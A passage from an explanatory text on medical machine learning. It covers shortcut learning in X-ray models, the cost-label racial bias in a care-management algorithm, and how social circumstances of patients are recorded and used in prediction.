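An X-ray shows the inside of the patient's body, but it also carries traces of how staff took it, so a model that reads X-rays can depend on staff decisions, as can one that reads orders or bills. If Ruth Keller were too weak to leave her bed, a radiographer would bring a portable machine to her, and the image would look different from one taken in the radiology department. Radiographers often place a small metal token beside the patient to mark left or right, and hospitals use different tokens. Some machines print text in a corner of the image. The image may also show a tube or a metal plate from earlier treatment.

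These traces can predict disease without being signs of it. Patients who need a portable X-ray are usually sicker than those who can walk to the radiology department, and a hospital full of seriously ill inpatients has more pneumonia than an outpatient clinic.

Most X-ray models of the past decade are convolutional neural networks. These networks pass small filters over the image to detect simple patterns such as edges, combine these into larger patterns over many layers, and turn the result into a probability. Training adjusts the filters to reduce the same penalty that logistic regression uses, and a pattern in the corner of the image can reduce that penalty just as well as one in the lungs.

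### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the models on other patients from those two institutions and on patients from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The study used 158,323 images in total, and most of the labels came from software that searched radiologists' written reports for signs of pneumonia.

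| Training images | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues pooled the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931, far above its 0.815 in Indiana. But it scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A model that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient will correctly order most pairs of one patient with the label and one without. The researchers ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images, and got an AUROC of 0.861.

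The network trained on both sources also did better in Indiana than either of the others, so pooling the data doesn't seem to have harmed it. But pooling made the internal test very misleading. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

To use the hospital as a shortcut, a network has to recognise it. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens helped, but the network didn't need them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the source with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

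A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later found that the two locations used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

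Some of the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals came from how the X-rays were labelled. At Mount Sinai, the software counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two sites.

### How unequal rates make the hospital useful

Suppose hospitals A and B each X-ray 1,000 patients. At A, 9% have pneumonia, and at B, 1% do. In both places, a shadow on the lung appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 12% of those without it. A model that recognises both the shadow and the hospital will learn these risks:

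| | Shadow | No shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 33% | 4.3% |
| Hospital B | 4.8% | 0.5% |

On the pooled patients, the model has an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for a model that uses only the shadow. But within each hospital, both models have an AUROC of 0.74. The improvement comes entirely from ranking hospital A's patients above hospital B's, which doesn't help a doctor at either hospital.

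Hospital C owns one machine like A's and one like B's, and 5% of the patients on each machine have pneumonia. The model's AUROC there is again 0.74, and its predicted risks are wrong. For a patient with a shadow who is X-rayed on the B-type machine, the model predicts a risk of 4.8%, when the true risk is 21%.

If the rates at A and B had been 9.9% and 0.1%, the model would have weighted the hospital more heavily than the shadow. It would have ranked a patient with clear lungs X-rayed on the A-type machine above a patient with a shadow X-rayed on the B-type machine, and its AUROC at C would have fallen to 0.62.

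In an experiment, Zech and colleagues built datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied the share of cases that came from each source.

| Rate at Mount Sinai (or A) and NIH (or B) | Example, pooled | Example, hospital C | Experiment, pooled | Experiment, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
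| 9% and 1% | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The pattern was similar but weaker when NIH had the higher rate. Indiana had so few cases that each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that unequal rates inflate internal scores than that they make a model perform worse elsewhere.

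### Hip fractures and matched patients

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from a single hospital system, Mount Sinai. About 3% showed a fracture. From the image alone, neural networks could identify the scanner model perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and predict fairly well whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). They predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. A model given no images, only facts such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, predicted fractures better (0.89).

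The researchers then tested whether the image model was detecting fractures or just recognising the circumstances in which fractures are common. For each test image with a fracture, they picked one without a fracture from as similar a patient as possible. If both patients are 80, have recently fallen and were X-rayed on the same machine, the model can tell them apart only by the bone.

| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUROC |
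|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model performed no better than chance. Matching only on age and sex, as some other studies had done, would have made it appear reliable.

However, this model was weak. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, then summarised it in ten numbers that captured the largest differences between images, which came mainly from the scanner. A thin fracture line could easily have been lost, leaving the model little to learn from except the circumstances of the X-ray. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to compare many models quickly.

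They also tested a much stronger model, built by William Gale and colleagues in Australia, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching. Gale's team had about twice as many training images and a higher proportion of fractures. One network found the hip joint and cropped the image around it, and a second examined the joint at high resolution. The Australian data included fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but the near-perfect score suggests that a model relies less on shortcuts, such as which scanner took the image, when it can detect the fracture clearly.

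### Collapsed lungs with a drain already in place

In a pneumothorax, air escapes into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so a model is most useful before anyone has put in a drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked all the pneumothorax images in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis, and the overall AUROC of 0.87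 hid this.

Doctors can leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so the cases without drains may also have been harder to see, which could explain part of the gap. Either explanation would make the overall score a poor guide to how the network would perform in an emergency department.

This is label leakage, as with the antibiotic orders in the first Epic sepsis model. External validation would probably miss it, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains and a network that detects drains could score well at all of them. Zech and colleagues warned that models relying on common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still be of little clinical use.

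Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such hidden groups. Experts can list and label the important subtypes in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also review the model's errors, as happened with the drains, though they may miss a rare subtype. Finally, a program can cluster the images by the network's internal features. In the pneumothorax data, 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. In a dataset of bone and joint images, the clusters did not separate the subtypes usefully.

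### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups wanted to train models before any hospital had a large set of suitable images. They often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a public collection, assembled partly from figures in scientific articles, and X-rays of other patients from the NIH.

When images of patients with COVID-19 come from one collection and images of patients without it come from another, any difference between the collections also distinguishes the two groups of patients. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models trained on such data and tested them on images from the Valencia region of Spain, where the models lost half of their predictive performance. In the final version of the paper, published in 2021, the AUROC fell from 0.99 on new images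 from the original collections to 0.76 on the Spanish images.

The researchers mapped the pixels that most affected the predictions. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the corners of the image and arrows that article authors had drawn. To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In the image without COVID-19, the new marker raised the predicted probability of the disease from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

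Some of the remaining 0.76 may have come from shortcuts. In both datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and networks can detect a patient's sex from a chest X-ray taken at any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of the disease accounted for a minority of the models' performance.

The models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

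### Knees that predicted beer drinking

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict something a knee X-ray should not reveal, whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study. The predictions were better than chance, but the researchers explained that the models were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer", according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

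The networks seem to have relied on differences in equipment and clinic markers, which would predict diet if eating habits varied between the clinics. A knee X-ray may also contain information about the patient's sex and weight, so part of the link to diet could come from the patient's body. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, reports that attempts to remove the misleading patterns helped only marginally because the models then learned others. The models could also learn the year an X-ray was taken.

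Researchers also use the same images to predict outcomes such as pain or the progress of arthritis. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found that 97% had trained models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27% had tested them on other data. Models that predicted knee surgery had the highest median AUROC, 0.87, compared with 0.78 for models that predicted damage to the joint. But surgery is only a proxy for the state of the knee, because whether a patient has it also depends on access to care.

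### Remedies

The most reliable remedy is to collect data in which the shortcut doesn't work. DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply images of patients both with and without the disease, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They trained a model on images of Spanish patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and the same period. Its AUROC on outside images was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for a model trained on about 20 times as many images from less comparable sources.

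Developers can also check a dataset before they train on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models that each detect one irrelevant difference, such as image sharpness. If one of them can separate the patients with COVID-19 from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

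Masking, which hides the misleading part of the image, has had mixed results. DeGrave and colleagues cropped away the outer part of each X-ray, along with many of the markers, but their networks performed no better at new hospitals. The networks probably relied on other differences instead, such as contrast or the patient's position. Gale's team cropped much more tightly, which also gave their network a more detailed image of the joint. That detail may have helped more than hiding the edges did.

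Experts can mark where the disease is in an image instead of hiding parts of it. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compared a network trained on whole-image labels with one trained on marked lesions, and the one trained on lesions did significantly better on outside data. Adding a large public dataset to the whole-image network's training made it worse at four of nine diseases, even in internal tests. Marking lesions takes far more expert time than searching reports, which is one reason most large datasets don't include these markings.

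A more technical approach tries to separate the features of the disease from those of the hospital. In adversarial training, a second network tries to guess the hospital from the first network's internal features, and the first network learns to make the guess fail. In simplified form, the first network minimises

penalty for wrong diagnoses − λ × (penalty for wrong guesses of the hospital),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding the hospital. This cannot work when all the patients with the disease come from one source and all the others from another. Removing every trace of the source would then remove the disease as well.

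Developers can use the same method to hide a patient's race or sex. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes models that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models that were best at identifying race and sex also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. Adversarial training and a method that rewards improvement in the worst-served group both reduced the gaps for other patients from the same hospital. On five other hospital datasets, the corrected models' overall accuracy remained high, but some of the models again had large gaps. The researchers advised hospitals to test purchased models on their own patients.

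### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer network designs haven't solved the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several designs on large public datasets and tested each trained model on the other datasets. All the designs did well on the data they were trained on and consistently worse on the rest, and the size of the drop depended more on which datasets were used for training and testing than on the design.

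Measures that depend on a fixed threshold fell much more than the AUROC. One network, the best of its group on the NIH images, had a sensitivity of 0.1% on a different dataset. This suggests that the models could still rank patients to some extent, but that their predicted risks had shifted so far that almost none crossed the threshold. A hospital might recover part of the loss by choosing a new threshold from its own data.

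Vision-language models take an image and a written question, and many have learned from far more varied material than the older networks. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose and medical models on chest X-rays and found that accuracy was acceptable overall but still collapsed on particular findings. The main result held up on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, so errors in the original labels are unlikely to explain it. These failures don't by themselves prove that the models relied on shortcuts, because a model can miss a finding for many reasons.

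Hospitals and companies increasingly build several tools on one large pre-trained model. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, warns that any shortcut in the shared model can spread to every tool built on it. *RoentMod*, another recent method, edits X-rays so that developers can see which changes alter a model's answer, much as DeGrave's team did by hand with the markers.

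### Imaging systems that held up

Some models have performed consistently in new places. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from the model's original source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. These scores are much lower than the 0.99 some early models achieved on their own data, but more believable. At the chosen threshold, the model found only about half of the patients with COVID-19.

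*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (2021) tested another COVID-19 tool as patients arrived at 12 American hospitals and found an AUROC of about 0.70, with no sign of decline over the months of the study. Even so, a doctor with access to a laboratory test would gain little from such a tool.

Breast cancer screening has produced much stronger evidence. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using an AI system or by two radiologists without it. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score, and one radiologist read most examinations while two read those with the highest scores. This group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and required 44% fewer readings.

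Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often aggressive. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI group would do no worse, and it did show this. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

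Several features of screening probably helped. Women attend because they are due for a check, and staff take nearly all the images in the same way, so the images contain few signs of a doctor's suspicion. Biopsies confirm the cancers, so the labels are more reliable than labels taken from written reports. Radiologists also made the final decisions. The trial did not test which of these features mattered, and it used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. Its result may not apply to an emergency department, where portable machines, drains and priority orders are common.

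### When a contextual cue is legitimate

Radiologists too interpret images more accurately when they know the patient's history, and a shadow on the lung isn't enough to diagnose pneumonia without symptoms that fit. A model that uses a patient's age is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. DeGrave gave the example of a system that classes a patient as elderly and so more likely to have COVID-19. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", but said that a doctor would expect the result to reflect signs of disease in the image.

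Whether a cue is legitimate depends partly on when it becomes available. Age is known before diagnosis, whereas a chest drain appears only afterwards. A portable X-ray falls somewhere in between because, like a lactate order, it reflects a judgement the ordering doctor has already made.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully automatic system can benefit from patient and hospital variables, whether or not anyone knows it is using them. But a radiologist who adjusts the system's score for the patient's history may count the same fact twice.

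Suppose 3% of patients who have a hip X-ray have a fracture, and a recent fall multiplies the odds by four. A radiologist who knows about the fall should raise the estimated risk from 3% to 11%. If the model has already inferred the fall from the image and reports 11%, a radiologist who assumes the score reflects only the bone will adjust for the fall again and reach 33%.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together. The loss in ranking was small, but the bigger problem in the example is calibration, since the predicted risk is three times too high. They suggest giving models the patient's details as explicit inputs and showing how much each contributes. A radiologist could then see that the score already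 accounted for the fall, and could still adjust for information the model lacked.

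## Social circumstances and the programme that used cost in place of need

Many American health systems have relied on an algorithm whose label is the cost of a patient's care, not a record of disease, even an imperfect one like the labels for sepsis and pneumonia. They used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems try to pick the patients who will benefit most, and usually assume these are the patients who need the most care. By industry estimates, risk tools of this type cover about 200 million Americans a year.

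Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. Using data from 2013 to 2015, they compared 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and primary care doctors considered those above the 55th.

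### Equal scores, unequal health

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

But the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, subsequent costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Anyone who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found almost no racial bias. The Society of Actuaries had judged the accuracy of ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

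Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Across all patients, Black patients had a higher average cost ($8,442 compared with $7,540) because they were sicker, so the shortfall appears only among equally ill patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of cause. Poorer patients may have trouble getting transport, time off work or child care, even when they have insurance. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or distrust. The paper cites a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to a Black or a white doctor, took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black. The hospital's data do not show how much each cause contributed.

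### How a barrier lowers cost but not need

Carol and Denise, two invented patients, are both 58 and have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and arthritis. Their doctors recommend eight clinic visits, four specialist visits and a year of medicine for each of them. Carol has a car and paid sick leave. Denise takes two buses to the clinic and loses a day's wages each time, and she takes less medicine than prescribed to save on out-of-pocket costs.

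| | Carol | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic visits ($200 each) | 8: $1,600 | 3: $600 |
| Specialist visits ($400 each) | 4: $1,600 | 1: $400 |
| Months of medicine ($250 each) | 12: $3,000 | 6: $1,500 |
| Emergency visits ($1,000 each) | 0 | 1: $1,000 |
| Total for the year | $6,200 | $3,500 |

The total follows a simple formula:

cost = (cost of recommended care × share received) + cost of emergencies.

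Both women need $6,200 of planned care. Denise receives about 40% of it, and the emergency visit makes up only part of the difference.

If nothing changes in the next year, a model that predicts $6,200 for Carol and $3,500 for Denise will be exactly right. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $5,000, it will take Carol but not Denise, who might gain more from a nurse who could arrange transport. Denise will also get the same score as a healthier patient who has only two of the four conditions but receives all the recommended care, so two groups can have equal scores and costs but different amounts of illness.

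Better training on the same label would not help. If a developer raised Denise's prediction to $6,200 to reflect her need, the error measured against that label would grow from zero to $2,700, and further training would reverse the change. Removing race from the inputs would not help either, because her past claims already reflect the care she missed. In a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus made the general point that treatment patients cannot get is cheaper by definition.

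### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how the bias affected enrolment by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. The Black share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used health data from the year the algorithm was predicting, which a hospital would not have when choosing patients.

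In a second experiment to test what a new label could achieve in practice, the researchers trained three models in the same way, again without race. They trained one to predict total cost, one to predict avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that flared up. They then looked at the top 3% of scores among patients held back from training.

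| Label | Black share of top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new top group accounted for a smaller share of all costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs, which these programmes mainly try to prevent. Even using avoidable cost as the label selected more Black patients than using total cost did. Avoidable costs would include Denise's emergency visit but not Carol's routine appointments.

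The doctors who made the final choices did little to correct the scores, although they could see more information about each patient. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have made the share 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%. Eligibility rules limited whom the doctors could enrol, so the comparison does not measure their judgement alone.

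The researchers contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the developer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The developer had not yet rolled out a new version when the paper was published, so this result doesn't show whether patients' care changed.

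A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, though apparently a better one. A patient has to see a doctor to receive a diagnosis, so the count may miss illness in the people who face the greatest barriers to care. The count also does not measure how much a patient would gain from the programme. Some very ill patients may already have all the help a nurse could offer.

### How little reaches the coded fields

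The claims in Denise's file would show that she missed care, but not why. Researchers use the term "social determinants of health" for circumstances such as housing, work, income and transport. Since 2015, American hospitals have been able to record such problems with diagnosis codes called Z codes.

Hospitals rarely code patients' social circumstances. Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts (2025), in *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, found a Z code for social risk on 2.1% of 7.07 million hospital admissions in 2022, counting one admission per patient. The rate was 19.2% for mental health and disability admissions but 1.6% for general medical ones. Within hospitals, it was 2.8% for patients with the least severe other illnesses and 1.5% for those with the most severe. Staff treating a very sick patient may have no time to ask about housing, or may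 not think to code it.

In the raw data, having a social problem on record looks protective, as asthma did in the pneumonia model. Of the patients with a Z code, 4.2% died within 30 days of leaving hospital, compared with 5.1% of those without one. Most of this gap disappeared once Chatterjee and colleagues adjusted for age, because patients with Z codes tended to be younger. When they also adjusted for sex, race and illness, the patients with codes were slightly more likely to die. A model that included age and illness would therefore be less likely to mistake a social problem for a protective factor, but it would still treat nearly everyone without a code as free of social problems.

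A patient's chance of getting a social code also depends on which staff they see. *Social Determinants of Health ICD-10 Code Use* reports that the yearly share of patients with a social code in one large health system rose from 6.9% to 10.3% over six years. Social work clinics entered about a third of the codes.

Payment rules may make the records more uneven. A recent Medicare rule increased what hospitals can receive for patients with unstable housing, according to *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*. In 2024, Medicare also began requiring hospitals to report how many inpatients they screened for social needs, but it has since withdrawn that measure and a related one, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026). ICD10monitor's *CMS removes SDoH reporting in OPPS CY 26 Final rule* describes the same change for outpatient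 departments and surgical centres. Housing codes could become more common while records of loneliness or poor transport become rarer, even if patients' lives stay the same.

### Notes and conversations

Clinical notes contain much more about social circumstances than the structured record does. Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, trained language models to find six topics in the notes of cancer patients in Boston: employment, housing, transport, parenthood, relationships and social support. The best model identified 45 of the 48 test patients whose notes mentioned an adverse circumstance (93.8%), whereas diagnosis codes identified one (about 2%).

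The broad definition of "adverse" included being single or having a child under 18, which a coder would seldom record as a problem. The researchers had also favoured patients with social work notes, so the files probably held more social information than usual. The models did worse on notes from another Boston hospital. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* describes a similar gap in Nantes, where a model found at least one social determinant for 95.8% of patients, compared with 2.8% for codes. But that model did worse on housing, income and education than on topics such as tobacco and marital status.

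These percentages rest on the assumption that staff notes are complete and accurate. But Weiner and colleagues' filmed visits showed that notes often omit psychosocial matters that patients raise. Ruth Keller's notes didn't mention that she was rationing her heart medicine, so no program could detect it from them.

Clinicians learn about patients' social circumstances mostly by talking to them. Bunce, Donovan and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Reported Social Risks and Clinician Decision Making*, asked 38 clinicians at 21 American community health centres to complete brief surveys on 610 encounters. Social circumstances had influenced care in 35% of them. For those encounters, clinicians cited conversation with the patient as a source of the information in 76% of responses, prior knowledge of the patient in 64% and the record in 46%. Only 40% of the patients had social screening results on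 file. The researchers chose clinicians whose patients had the most screening data, so clinicians elsewhere may rely on the record even less.

Screening results may also go unused. *Ships Passing in the Night*, a conference paper from August 2026, describes observations of 74 primary care consultations. Most conversations about social needs were with patients whose records had no flag for such needs, and most flagged patients had no such conversation. Doctors seemed to respond to other cues, such as foot problems.

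### Whether social data improve prediction

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk* reports that adding social data to clinical data raised the AUROC by 0.11, a large gain. The combined model was also less likely to underestimate risk for disadvantaged patients. *Quantifying the Predictive Power of Social Determinants of Health*, a Dutch study of heart disease and diabetes, found that medical data predicted best, but that a small set of social variables added substantially to their predictive power.

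Other studies of heart disease have found smaller gains from adding social circumstances. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* found that unemployment was strongly associated with death from cardiovascular disease, but adding it to an established risk score improved the score only modestly. The paper describes earlier findings as inconclusive, with several studies showing no improvement.

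A strong risk factor can add little to a model's accuracy if the model already includes the factor's effects. Unemployment may harm the heart partly through smoking and high blood pressure, which heart risk scores include. Readmission may depend more directly on whether anyone can collect a prescription or drive the patient to a follow-up visit, and hospital data contain little information about either. This could explain some of the difference between the studies, though they also used different populations and baseline models.

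The source of the data matters too. The Dutch researchers linked medical records to national statistics on each person, which few American hospitals could do. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest replacing Z codes with neighbourhood data, such as local poverty rates. Clinicians would not have to ask, but the data would miss a poor patient on a wealthy street. Cromer, Hysong and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction*, compared survey answers with neighbourhood measures for nine chronic conditions. Including both improved many of their risk scores, and income and education carried most of the information in the survey answers.

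### The dispute over social inputs

Supporters of social inputs argue that leaving them out does not make a model neutral. The cost algorithm excluded race and was still biased, and a readmission model that ignores homelessness will underestimate the risk for homeless patients. Clinicians also use this information when they have it, as the community health centre survey shows.

Opponents worry that a model will learn to predict worse care for poorer patients and help perpetuate it. Whether this happens depends partly on the label. Suppose Denise is new to her insurer, so the cost model has her four diagnoses but not her past spending. If one in five patients with those diagnoses faces barriers like hers and the rest are like Carol, the model will predict the group's average cost for her, $5,660, and she will qualify for the programme. If the developer adds a field that identifies patients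 with such barriers, her predicted cost will fall to $3,500, which is more accurate, but she will no longer qualify. If the label were emergency visits instead of cost, the same field would raise her score.

How a hospital uses the prediction also matters. If patients without stable housing have a high predicted risk of complications, the hospital could arrange a place for them to recover after surgery, or refuse them the operation.

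Language models can respond to social details even without being trained to predict cost. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social descriptions. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. They more often directed patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in ten models. The odds that they recommended a mental health assessment were about 1.5 times as high for low-income and unemployed patients as for the comparison group.

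Some differences of this kind are justified. A doctor who gives a homeless patient the same insulin plan as everyone else, without asking where the patient will store the insulin, makes a contextual error. But income does not change whether a patient medically needs a scan, so the imaging result is hard to defend. These studies tested written cases. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes the Omar team's plans to move on to simulated conversations and hospital pilots.

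Xie, Spice and colleagues (2025), in *Patient and clinician acceptability of automated extraction of social drivers of health*, showed 19 patients with social needs and 14 clinicians a hypothetical system that would find such needs in old notes and display them to the care team. On average, patients rated its acceptability 3.9 out of 5 and clinicians rated it 3.6. Some patients liked the idea of not having to retell painful experiences. Others feared that a new doctor would judge them or that insurers would use the information against them. Patients objected most to using employment information, which they considered least relevant to their care. Both groups worried about outdated entries and about raising problems that the clinic could not help with.

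The interviews were few and the system was hypothetical, but a larger survey cited by Xie and colleagues found that 20% of primary care patients were uncomfortable with having social needs in their record. Discomfort rose with the number of needs, so the patients who should benefit most from the data may be the least willing to provide it. Mistakes can also be harmful. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes software that searched hospital notes for people who use drugs. It outperformed diagnosis codes, but its positive predictive value was only 54%. Xie and colleagues recommend showing the date and original sentence beside each extracted item, and letting patients check the entries through an online portal.

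Some researchers use social data to check a model without giving the model the data. *Unmasking Societal Biases in Respiratory Support for ICU Patients* (2025) compares how well models of mechanical ventilation perform for patients in different social circumstances. *KAISEN* (2026) provides a method for such audits with 15 patient characteristics, and notes that audits rarely cover all the main areas of social life at once. Using social data only for audits avoids the risk that a field such as income will lower a patient's score, but somebody still has to collect the data. A hospital that stops recording housing problems to protect patients' privacy cannot check whether its model works for patients without a stable home.

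## Pain and suicide risk: what patients report and the record lacks

Only the patient can say how much a knee hurts or whether life feels worth living, but the structured record seldom holds the patient's answer. It usually has a radiologist's grade or a diagnosis code instead, and researchers have trained most models on these. They have also tried using patients' answers as the label for a model of knee pain and as an input to models of suicide risk.

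### Two labels for one knee X-ray

Osteoarthritis gradually damages the cartilage and bone of a joint. Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale to grade its severity on an X-ray from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. Many people with a low grade have severe pain, and some with a badly damaged joint have very little pain.

In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from factors outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, or from damage inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure. Social and psychological support would help with the first cause, and physiotherapy, drugs or surgery with the second.

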